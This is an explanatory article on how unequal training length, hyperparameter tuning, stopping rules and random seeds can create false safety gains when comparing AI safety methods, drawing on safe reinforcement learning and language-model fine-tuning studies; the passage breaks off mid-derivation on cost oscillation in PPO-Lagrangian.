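# Unequal training, tuning and stopping in comparisons of AI safety methods

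## How safety methods are trained and compared

AI safety research relies heavily on comparisons between training methods. A researcher who proposes a new method trains one system with it and another with an existing method (the baseline), then measures both on the same test. If the new system does less harm or withstands attacks better, the researcher credits the new method. That conclusion is justified only if both systems were otherwise trained equally well and had their settings adjusted with equal care. If the baseline stopped training early, or nobody adjusted its settings carefully, the new method can score better even when it is no improvement.

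*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) contains a clear case of unequal training. The benchmark measures how well simulated robots keep working when their sensors, motors or surroundings change. Its baselines include PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. Its robust methods include ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which runs PPO alongside a second network that distorts the robot's sensor readings and is rewarded when the robot does badly. On the standard control tasks, PPO trained for 2 million steps, while ATLA and an extended version, ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million. ATLA-SA was the strongest robust method among those that learn by interacting with the environment. The distorted readings may have made it strong, but the roughly 3 million extra steps might have done some of the same for PPO. Only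 a run of PPO at 5 million steps, or of ATLA-SA at 2 million, would separate the two explanations.

Chen and colleagues disclose the gap and defend it. They kept ATLA's official configuration, and the original experiments used the same training lengths: 976 rounds of 2,048 steps for PPO and 2,441 rounds for ATLA. The longer run also has a technical reason, since *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which introduced ATLA, reports that training against an adversary typically takes more steps to converge. But none of this shows how PPO would perform with the extra steps. Following the precedent keeps the new results comparable with the old ones but also repeats the old imbalance. A later paper, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), trained ATLA for only 2 million steps on three of the robots, but compared it with another form of adversarial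 training. Equal budgets are feasible, since Chen and colleagues matched the number of training interactions across all five methods they ran on two harder robot tasks.

### Training runs, settings and seeds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Each adjustment is a gradient step. The training program takes a small batch of data, computes how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the error. With a fixed dataset, one pass through all the data is an epoch. In reinforcement learning, the system, or agent, instead generates data by acting in an environment, usually a simulator, and each action counts as one environment step. A model's training budget is the amount of training it receives, measured in any of these units or in computing time.

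Environment steps, gradient steps and computing time do not convert simply into one another. In Chen and colleagues' PPO runs, the agent collects 2,048 environment steps, and the algorithm then passes over them ten times in batches of 64. Each round therefore has 320 gradient steps, or roughly 312,000 over the 2 million environment steps. Two methods with equal environment steps can also differ fourfold in computing time. On a simulated walking robot, a million environment steps took 0.4 hours with PPO and 1.6 hours with SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard algorithm.

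Researchers choose some quantities, called hyperparameters, before training. These include the learning rate (which scales each gradient step), the batch size and the size of the network. Researchers can seldom derive good values from theory, so they try several settings and keep the best. The number of settings they try for a method is its tuning budget.

During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The stopping rule determines when training ends or which checkpoint is reported, such as the last one or the one with the best score. Chen and colleagues normally report the final checkpoint, except for an algorithm named RFQI, for which they use the algorithm's own rule of picking the best-scoring checkpoint.

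Researchers usually divide their data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints, and a test set that they don't use until the end. If they choose a checkpoint by its test score instead, the score overstates the model's performance, because they have selected partly for luck on those test items. The division is often less clear in reinforcement learning. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars to drive safely and found that the simulator mapped every evaluation scenario back into the pool of 10,000 training scenarios, so their results on those roads measure driving in familiar conditions.

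A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the initial weights, the order of the data and, in reinforcement learning, the agent's exploratory actions. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different results. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of agents with effectively the same configuration, and the share of test drives that ended in catastrophe, meaning accident costs above four times the permitted level, differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points between the sets. They report a 12-point safety gain on the hardest roads, so they treat its direction as detectable but its size as imprecise.

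*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) studied the same problem on a larger scale, with eight algorithms, eight tasks and 20 seeds for each pairing. The 95% confidence interval around an average score extended about 90% of that average to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Small samples can also understate the uncertainty. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

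### Safe reinforcement learning

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a single score to raise. At each step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi$ (a rule that gives each possible action a probability), and receives a reward $r_t$. Training aims at a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode. A designer could discourage accidents by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but would then have to guess the right exchange rate between progress and accidents. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping the two apart, with the constrained Markov decision process as the standard formalism. It adds a separate cost $c_t$ at each step and a cost limit $d$:

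$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

Some papers discount later rewards and costs, but Ray and colleagues' experiments use the plain sums. In Safety Gym, the suite of tasks that accompanied their paper, a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among danger zones and fragile objects. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and their experiments set $d = 25$. A robot therefore counts as safe if it averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode, so it can meet the limit despite one disastrous episode if several others are clean.

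PPO does the learning in most of the methods that researchers compare on these tasks. It works in rounds. The agent acts for a while under its current policy. A second network, the value function, estimates the return to expect from each state, and the algorithm computes for each action an advantage $A_t$: how much better things went than that estimate. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximising

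$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, the objective offers nothing for making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one round. This keeps the policy from lurching after a lucky batch. Plain PPO ignores cost entirely.

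PPO-Lagrangian adds the cost limit. It replaces the return with the combined objective $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, in which the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ acts as a price on cost. The right price is hard to know beforehand. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fixed it at 25 different values between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks and found that the best value depends strongly on the task. PPO-Lagrangian therefore adjusts the price during training:

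$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 25$, and that the latest episodes cost 65 on average. The price rises by 0.01 × 40, to 0.9, and the next policy update weighs accidents more heavily. If the average cost then drops to 15, the price falls to 0.8. A full round consists of collecting episodes, updating $\lambda$ from their average cost, and running PPO on the policy and on two value functions, one for reward and one for cost.

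The Lagrange multiplier lags behind the policy's behaviour because it accumulates past violations. The policy can therefore alternate between exceeding the limit and staying under it during training, and a run may need many rounds before the multiplier and policy settle. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a new method with a PPO-Lagrangian baseline. The baseline failed to converge on two tasks that the paper describes as quite simple, and the paper gives slow convergence of the multiplier as the likely reason. On four other tasks, the baseline had not converged after a million steps. Such a baseline is undertrained if further training would have improved the measure that the paper reports.

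Safer methods usually perform worse on these benchmarks. On a set of tasks where robots must run without exceeding a speed limit, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, found that PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% relative to PPO. A low cost means little by itself, because a car that stays parked also avoids collisions. On Tetteh and Fleming's hardest roads, 28.6% of the test drives under their new method had zero cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% under PPO-Lagrangian, so part of their safety gain may come from cars that hardly drive.

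Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the cost limit below any agent that keeps it. Between two agents that keep it, one beats the other if it has a higher return or a lower rate of cost over all of training, and is no worse on the other measure. They state this second rule only for agents trained for the same number of environment interactions. They tuned their algorithms by hand, and they caution against taking the results as the best each algorithm can do.

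### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered on purpose. An attacker takes an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and adds a change $\delta$, too small for a person to notice or mind, that makes a classifier get the label wrong. Benchmarks limit the change, usually by setting a maximum $\epsilon$ on how much any pixel's value may change. Chen and colleagues, for example, use a limit of 8/255 of the brightness range when they train ATLA on a driving task. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Since nobody can try every possible $\delta$, papers report accuracy against a particular attack, and a stronger attack may lower it.

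The standard defence is adversarial training, which shows the network altered images as it learns:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error. The inner part searches for the most damaging change to the image, in practice by taking several gradient steps. The outer part trains the weights to give the right label despite that change. With ten search steps, each batch needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so an epoch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Two defences trained for the same number of epochs may therefore have used very different amounts of computation. ATLA applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, using a trained network to search for damaging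 changes to sensor readings.

### Language-model safety

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. Developers then train it further on smaller, chosen datasets, which is called fine-tuning. Many safety papers take a finished model and compare ways of fine-tuning it. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that it trains. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million. The rank is another hyperparameter, and the learning rate that suits LoRA may not suit full fine-tuning.

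Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to these marks and then use an algorithm such as PPO to raise the predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Ji and colleagues also cite studies in which the constrained approach, safe reinforcement learning, made language models less toxic.

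To measure the outcome, researchers send the model unsafe prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The judge may be a person but is often another language model. If 30 of 500 answers are harmful, the harmfulness rate is 6%. A model that refuses every request scores zero, so researchers also need to measure usefulness.

### Confounds and other errors

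A confound is a difference between the compared conditions, other than the method, that could explain the result. ATLA-SA's three million extra training steps are a confound. Another is choosing the new method's learning rate from a search over 50 values while copying the baseline's from an old paper. Running more seeds does not remove a confound. With a hundred runs of each method, the estimated difference between them would be very precise, but it would still include any effect of the extra steps.

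Seed noise, by contrast, can favour either method, and averaging over more runs reduces it. Test contamination occurs when the training data includes test items, so a good score may reflect memory. An unreliable judge mislabels answers, which distorts the harmfulness rate even when both models had identical training. Contamination and judging errors become confounds when they affect one method more than the other, as when a judge mistakes long refusals for harmful answers and only one model writes long refusals.

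## How unequal effort can look like a safety gain

Some algebra helps to separate what a method contributes from what a confound contributes. Write $S_M(T, k, s)$ for the average score that method $M$ would get, over many repeats, when a researcher trains it for length $T$, tries $k$ hyperparameter settings and applies stopping rule $s$. The score here measures harm, such as cost per episode or harmfulness rate, so lower is better. Suppose that a new method A and a baseline B differ only in how long they trained. The observed gap then splits in two:

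$$S_A(T_A) - S_B(T_B) = \underbrace{\big[S_A(T_A) - S_B(T_A)\big]}_{\text{method term}} + \underbrace{\big[S_B(T_A) - S_B(T_B)\big]}_{\text{training-length term}}$$

The method term compares A and B at the same training length. The training-length term is how much the score of the baseline, B, would change if it trained as long as A. The researcher sees only their sum, because both terms contain $S_B(T_A)$, the score of a run that nobody carried out. In the comparison of ATLA-SA with PPO, that run is PPO at 5 million steps.

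Tuning and stopping add further terms. Giving the baseline A's value of each quantity, one at a time, yields

$$\begin{aligned} S_A(T_A,k_A,s_A) - S_B(T_B,k_B,s_B) ={}& \big[S_A(T_A,k_A,s_A) - S_B(T_A,k_A,s_A)\big] && \text{method}\\ &+ \big[S_B(T_A,k_A,s_A) - S_B(T_B,k_A,s_A)\big] && \text{training length}\\ &+ \big[S_B(T_B,k_A,s_A) - S_B(T_B,k_B,s_A)\big] && \text{tuning}\\ &+ \big[S_B(T_B,k_B,s_A) - S_B(T_B,k_B,s_B)\big] && \text{stopping rule} \end{aligned}$$

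The total is exact, but the size of each term depends on the order of the steps. A researcher could equalise training length by extending the baseline's run to $T_A$ or by cutting A's run to $T_B$. These two choices give different term sizes whenever extra training helps one method more than the other.

Tetteh and Fleming report enough to separate the effect of a new method from the effect of a mismatched baseline. On a simulated race track, 8.0% of test drives under their new method ended in catastrophe. The rate was 18.3% for a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with a different number of policy updates, a different starting multiplier and different seeds, but 2.5% for a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with a configuration closer to the new method's. The choice of baseline therefore reversed the result, since the new method's rate was 10.3 points lower than the first baseline's and 5.5 points higher than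 the closer one's. The mismatch between the two baselines accounts for the 15.8-point difference. Neither the 5.5 nor the 15.8 is firm, because the closer baseline had only two runs and no car finished even one stage of the track. Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from this track.

### The best of many settings

In an invented example, two methods differ only in name. Across the plausible settings, the harmfulness rate of each follows a bell curve with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A researcher tries 20 settings for the "new" method and reports the lowest rate, but runs the baseline only once, at a default setting that is no better or worse than a typical one. On average the baseline scores 12% and the new method about 8.3%, so unequal tuning alone produces a gap of about 3.7 points.

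To see where 8.3% comes from, let $F(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen setting gives a rate of at most $x$. The best of $k$ settings is worse than $x$ only if all $k$ are worse than $x$, which has probability $(1-F(x))^k$. The expected best rate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \int_0^\infty (1 - F(x))^k\,dx \;\approx\; \mu - c_k\,\sigma,$$

where the approximation holds for a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The factor $c_k$ depends only on the number of trials. It is 0 for one trial, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, and 12 − 1.87 × 2 is about 8.3. *Show Your Work* (2019) set out the same argument for the highest validation score in a random search, where each setting is an independent draw. Papers usually report only the best result, which hides how many trials stood behind it, as *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation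 of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) points out. Its example is RoBERTa, a language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT partly because of a larger tuning budget.

The first few trials bring most of the benefit. If the researcher had tried just five settings for the baseline, the false gap would have shrunk from 3.7 points to 1.4. The gap also grows in proportion to $\sigma$, so unequal tuning matters little for a method that works about equally well at any setting. A published default may be better than a typical setting because somebody tuned it, or worse because they tuned it for another task.

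The difference between good and bad training settings can be larger than the effect under study. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$, a parameter that governs how closely the model stays to its starting point. On a model with 4 billion weights, the best setting rated about 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to winning 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. The whole improvement from DPO was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model rated lower than before training. Elo here measures the quality of chat answers, not their safety, but a safety paper that uses DPO as its baseline also has to choose a learning rate and $\beta$.

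*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) studied optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, and found that tuning one setting could account for an entire claimed gain. Several new optimisers had been reported to train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. None of the new optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

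Giving each method the same number of trials removes the tuning term, but the winner can still depend on that number. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one method averages 12% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and another averages 11% with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one trial each, the steadier method wins by a point on average. With 20 each, the more variable method wins, because its best result averages 8.3% and the steadier method's averages 9.1%. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, a large study of agents that learn from recorded data, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that rankings changed with the number of trials. On their robot-control and navigation tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

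Tuning trials also help only if the researcher selects settings on a measure that tracks the reported one. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the DPO setting with the lowest validation loss, it scored on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst on chat benchmarks. For their smallest model, it was the worst setting. A researcher who tunes a baseline for task reward and then compares it on safety may have run many trials without making the baseline any safer.

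### A better setting or a lucky seed

The 20 trials in the example differ partly because some settings are better and partly because some runs were lucky. Let $\sigma_h^2$ be the variance that comes from the settings and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance that comes from luck. If the researcher picks the best trial and reruns its setting with new seeds, the share of the apparent gain that survives is, on average,

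$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

If all the variance comes from the settings, the retest again gives about 8.3%. If half comes from the settings and half from luck, it gives 10.1%, and if all of it comes from luck, the rate returns to 12%. A better setting does make the model safer, but it is a mistake to credit the method for that improvement. An apparent improvement from a lucky seed can't be reproduced.

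A tuned method can score much worse when it is retested on new seeds. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) used automatic tuners on Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a two-jointed arm. Lower scores are better. One tuner, which tested each setting on a single seed, found settings that scored 71 on average during tuning and 341 on ten new seeds. Simple random search with three seeds per setting had a much smaller gap, scoring 88 during tuning and 99 on new seeds. The paper warns against comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a baseline's score on new ones.

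Whether scores vary more across settings or across seeds depends on how far the search has gone. Omi and colleagues found more variation across settings in 92% of their 731 algorithm-dataset pairs. In those cases, running more seeds cannot make up for trying too few settings. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so which good setting comes out on top depends a lot on luck.

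The choice of test prompts also adds random error. A harmfulness rate of 12% measured on 500 randomly drawn prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If all the trials use the same prompts, some of that error cancels when the trials are compared, but a setting can still score best because it happens to suit those 500 prompts. A retest therefore needs new prompts as well as new seeds.

### Training for different lengths

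For an invented example of a training-length term, let two safe reinforcement learning methods have costs that fall towards the same level at different speeds:

$$C_A(T) = 20 + 80\,e^{-T}, \qquad C_B(T) = 20 + 80\,e^{-T/2},$$

with $T$ in millions of environment steps and a cost limit of 25. Both start at a cost of 100 and both end at 20. A gets there twice as fast.

| Comparison | Steps for A | Steps for B | Cost of A | Cost of B | A minus B |
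|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, short | 2 million | 2 million | 30.8 | 49.4 | −18.6 |
| Unequal, A longer | 6 million | 2 million | 20.2 | 49.4 | −29.2 |
| Unequal, B longer | 2 million | 6 million | 30.8 | 24.0 | +6.8 |
| Equal, medium | 6 million | 6 million | 20.2 | 24.0 | −3.8 |
| Equal, long | 20 million | 20 million | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

A paper that compared A after 6 million training steps with B after 2 million would report that A meets the limit and that B exceeds it almost twofold. Extending B's run to 6 million steps gives a method term of −3.8 and a training-length term of −25.4. Cutting A's run to 2 million steps instead gives a method term of −18.6 and a training-length term of only −10.6. Both splits are correct, but the first compares the methods after 6 million steps and the second compares them after 2 million.

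Comparing the methods at equal budgets can also mislead. A is better when both train for 2 million steps, which is an advantage for anyone who can't train longer. It also causes fewer accidents while it learns, which matters if the learning happens on a physical robot. But it would be wrong to claim that A produces safer agents, because the difference disappears with enough training.

### Why the bias can run either way

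An undertrained or badly tuned baseline nearly always gets a worse score than it should on an ordinary performance measure, which makes the new method look better by comparison. Safety comparisons are less predictable because they measure both harm and usefulness, and too little effort can either raise or lower measured harm.

An undertrained agent may look safe because it does very little. On Tetteh and Fleming's race track, the average cost of six groups of agents rose almost linearly with the distance they drove (a correlation of 0.978), although the two most active groups account for much of that pattern. Something similar can happen when language models are fine-tuned, because a model that has barely learned its new task has also had less opportunity to lose its refusals. *DataRx* (2026) compared two learning rates and found that the higher one generally gave better task accuracy. It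 suggests that earlier studies, which used cautious rates, may have underestimated how much safety the models lost.

An undertrained agent can also look unsafe because its Lagrange multiplier hasn't risen far enough. If the multiplier starts at zero and rises by 0.4 per round, as in the earlier example, it takes ten rounds to reach 4. If the agent only starts avoiding hazards when the multiplier reaches 4, a researcher who stops after five rounds will see an agent that ignores the limit. Some methods break the limit early on purpose. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) describes one that loosens the constraint at first so that the agent can explore, then tightens it. On one drone task, the method's early costs were close to those of an algorithm with no cost limit.

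Tomilin and colleagues observed both patterns on one task, in which a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained methods exceeded the cost limit of 25 during training but finished with average costs between 12 and 19. A fourth method, FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, never exceeded the limit. It finished with a cost of 3 and a reward of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian, so it barely ran. Anyone who compared the four methods while the others were still over the limit would have ranked FOCOPS first, though it finished last by reward. FOCOPS trained for the same 500 million steps as the others, so a shorter run did not cause its low reward. Poor settings may have, because Tomilin and colleagues tried alternative settings only on three other tasks.

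Those searches also showed that unequal tuning can skew a comparison of rewards without affecting the safety measure. On a task where the agent pushes a block past hazards, lowering PPO's clipping range $\epsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. FOCOPS scored 50 with its base settings. A paper that left $\epsilon$ at 0.3 could therefore report that FOCOPS earns twice the reward at the same level of safety, and checking only the costs would not reveal the unequal tuning.

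Harm can also rise and then fall within one run, so a difference in training length can make a method look either safer or less safe, depending on where the two runs stopped. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small language models for five epochs on harmless tasks. Harmfulness generally rose over the first two epochs and fell later, and the two largest models finished about as safe as they had started. If a baseline with this pattern were stopped after two epochs and compared with a defence trained for five, the defence would look safer even if the extra training were its only difference.

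Some of the change in such curves comes from how the judge scores answers. Models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions started answering unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. In that case, further training makes a baseline look more dangerous when it has only become less coherent.

### How to tell a real gain from each term

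Each term calls for its own evidence.

- **Training length.** An observer needs the baseline's curve, for both harm and usefulness, out to the length that the new method received. If both measures are flat between $T_B$ and $T_A$, the training-length term is close to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) makes an argument of this kind for a safe reinforcement learning method that kept improving in a run 125% longer, while its baselines, it reports, had levelled off. The baseline's longer run should also have a learning-rate schedule planned for that length. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is a poor substitute for a finished short one.

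- **Tuning.** The observer needs every trial for both methods, including the failures, and the measure that the researcher used to choose among them. A real gain remains when both methods have the same number of trials. One learning rate shared by all methods is not enough, as *AsFT* (2025) illustrates. It compares a defence against harmful fine-tuning with two others, which kept harmful answers rare only within a narrow range of learning rates. The wider range of the new defence is a real advantage, but it's a different claim from being safer when each defence uses its own best learning rate.

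- **Luck.** The researcher has to rerun the chosen settings of both methods with seeds and test items that played no part in the choice. A gap that closes on the rerun was mostly selection.

- **Stopping rule.** Scores at every saved checkpoint let the observer apply one rule to both methods. If the new method reports its best checkpoint and the baseline its last, the best-of-$k$ argument applies again. The effect is weaker for neighbouring checkpoints, which resemble each other, but it can be large in adversarial training, where robust accuracy often peaks before the end.

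Sometimes a run of equal length is too expensive, and the comparison has to be judged by which method trained longer. If the baseline trained longer than the new method and was still improving, the new method's lead at equal length would be larger than the reported one, so the imbalance strengthens the claim. This reasoning requires knowing whether the baseline was still improving. Two or three checkpoints are seldom enough to tell when the measure is harm, which may rise before it falls.

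## Training length in safe reinforcement learning

Training budgets in safe reinforcement learning range from 1 million to 500 million environment steps. In the original Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues trained two simple driving robots, Point and Car, for 10 million steps, and a four-legged robot called Doggo for 100 million. Newer results on similar tasks come from OmniSafe, a software library that documents three classes of algorithm separately, each with its own training budget. *On-Policy Algorithms* covers methods that learn only from fresh experience, *Off-Policy Algorithms* covers methods that also reuse stored experience, and *Model-based Algorithms* covers methods that learn to predict the environment.

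| Study | Algorithms | Tasks | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | On-policy | Point and Car | 10 million |
| Ray and colleagues | On-policy | Doggo | 100 million |
| OmniSafe | On-policy | Six speed-limit tasks, eight navigation tasks | 10 million |
| OmniSafe | Off-policy | Five speed-limit tasks | 1 million |
| OmniSafe | Off-policy | Humanoid speed-limit task, four navigation tasks | 3 million |
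| OmniSafe | Model-based | Two navigation tasks | 1 million |
| Spoor and colleagues | On-policy | Eight tasks | 35 million |
| Tomilin and colleagues | Mostly on-policy | Eight tasks at three difficulty levels | 500 million |

### Why the budgets differ

PPO is an on-policy algorithm. Its objective compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, so old data becomes less useful as the policy changes. In Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX benchmark, PPO trains on each batch six times and then discards it. SAC, an off-policy algorithm, keeps past steps in a replay buffer and reuses them, on average 16 times each in the same benchmark. It can do this because it learns a Q-function, an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state, and the action need not come from the current policy. These estimates are biased, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization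 via World Model Learning* (2025). According to the same paper, PPO-Lagrangian has more stable updates but needs more samples.

Model-based methods can learn even more from each environment step. *SafeDreamer* (2023) describes a training loop that first fits a world model, a network that predicts the robot's future observations, rewards and costs. The loop then trains the policy on sequences generated by the world model, which do not count as environment steps, and updates the Lagrange multiplier. Finally, the robot acts for one episode in the actual environment, which adds data for the next cycle.

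A low step count therefore doesn't mean little training. Reusing data also takes computing time. On CRAX's robot-arm task, 500 million steps took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC.

Hardware also limits how long researchers can train. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, runs its simulations on ordinary processors and peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second in Tomilin and colleagues' tests. At that speed, 500 million steps take between 7 and 46 hours. CRAX runs on a graphics processor and reached about a million steps per second on two of the three tasks they timed. Their full evaluation took two weeks, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. They also made several inherited tasks harder because they could train for longer, so an agent trained for 10 million steps in CRAX is not at the same stage as one trained for 10 million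 in Safety Gym.

Even on closely matched tasks, agents can progress at different rates over the same number of steps. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian for 2 million steps on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, once in CRAX and once in Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds each. In both, the reward ended near 3,000 and the cost oscillated around the limit of 25. But the reward levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The two setups differ in how they simulate contact with the ground, in network size and in how they bound the robot's actions. Stopping both runs at 1 million steps would leave only the Safety-Gymnasium agent undertrained, even though the algorithm and number of steps were the same.

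For PPO-Lagrangian, the number of rounds also matters, because the multiplier changes once per round. OmniSafe's default run has 500 rounds of 20,000 steps, or 10 million steps in total. Its documentation also offers a shorter run with 500 rounds of 2,048 steps, or about 1 million in total. The multiplier can change 500 times in both runs, but each round of the shorter one contains only about two new episodes instead of 20, so the cost estimate used for each change includes much less new data.

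### What a comparison at unequal lengths can support

Giving every method the same number of steps would hide the main advantage of sample-efficient methods, which is that they learn from less experience. A paper may instead plot such a method's learning curve against a horizontal line that marks the final score of a baseline trained for longer. Suppose the curve crosses the line after 1 million steps and the baseline trained for 10 million. The new method has matched the baseline's final score with a tenth of the experience, but the baseline may not have needed all 10 million steps. It may have reached that score after 3 million and stayed there. The horizontal line hides this, so the plot should include the baseline's whole curve.

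In OmniSafe's tables, SafeLOOP, which plans ahead with a learned model, earned a reward of 22.9 with a cost of 0.04 after 1 million steps on a navigation task called PointGoal1. PPO-Lagrangian earned 13.0 with a cost of 25.8 after 10 million steps. It trained for ten times as many steps, so a shorter run can't explain its lower reward. The result supports the claim that SafeLOOP learns from fewer steps. It doesn't show that SafeLOOP would still lead after unlimited training, because PPO-Lagrangian might keep improving past 10 million steps.

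The comparison has other weaknesses. OmniSafe's model-based runs have a cost limit of 1, while the on-policy runs have a limit of 25. The stricter limit makes SafeLOOP's result more impressive, but the model-based runs also use separately named versions of the tasks, which could help or hurt. SafeLOOP's lead also depends on the baseline. It falls from 10.0 points to 4.4 against TRPO-Lagrangian, which puts the same multiplier on an older relative of PPO and earned 18.5 with a cost of 23.0.

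If the method trained for fewer steps scores lower, we can conclude very little from the comparison. CAPPETS, another model-based method in OmniSafe, earned a reward of only 9.5 on PointGoal1, with a cost of 0.6. It trained on a tenth as much experience as PPO-Lagrangian and had a much stricter cost limit, and either difference could explain its lower reward.

Tomilin and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy methods at an equal 500 million steps on four tasks, and neither class was consistently better. SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks. It earned a reward of 4,988 on a task where a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian earned more on two other tasks, where SAC-Lagrangian finished with costs of 5.4 and 0.4, well below the limit. With so many steps, any early advantage that off-policy methods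 gained from reusing data may have disappeared, so these final scores are weak evidence of which method learns from less experience.

Short runs can also understate how much a constraint reduces reward, because a speed limit, for example, has no effect on reward until the agent can run fast enough to break it. OmniSafe originally trained its off-policy algorithms for 1 million steps on a task where a humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit. None of them broke the limit, and OmniSafe suggests that the agents may not have fully learned to run, so it reports the results after 3 million steps. By then, ordinary SAC earned a reward of 6,040 with a cost of 41, and SAC-Lagrangian earned 5,940 with a cost of 18, so the constraint seems to reduce reward by only 2%. In OmniSafe's on-policy results after 10 million steps, ordinary PPO earned 9,116 with a cost of 960, and PPO-Lagrangian earned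 6,624 with a cost of 6, a 27% reduction in reward. PPO and SAC are different algorithms, so the extra steps may not fully explain the larger reduction.

Practice on other tasks should also count towards the budget. In one experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on easy versions of a task before the hardest version. They split the same total number of steps equally across the levels, so the practice added no extra training. It raised performance on a robot-arm task for every method except one, but did not improve performance on a navigation task.

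### Why the cost swings

The multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian reacts late, and a simplified model shows why this makes the cost oscillate. Let $x = J_C - d$ be the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and let $\lambda^*$ be the price at which the policy's cost stays constant. If the price is above $\lambda^*$ the cost falls, and if it is below, the cost rises:

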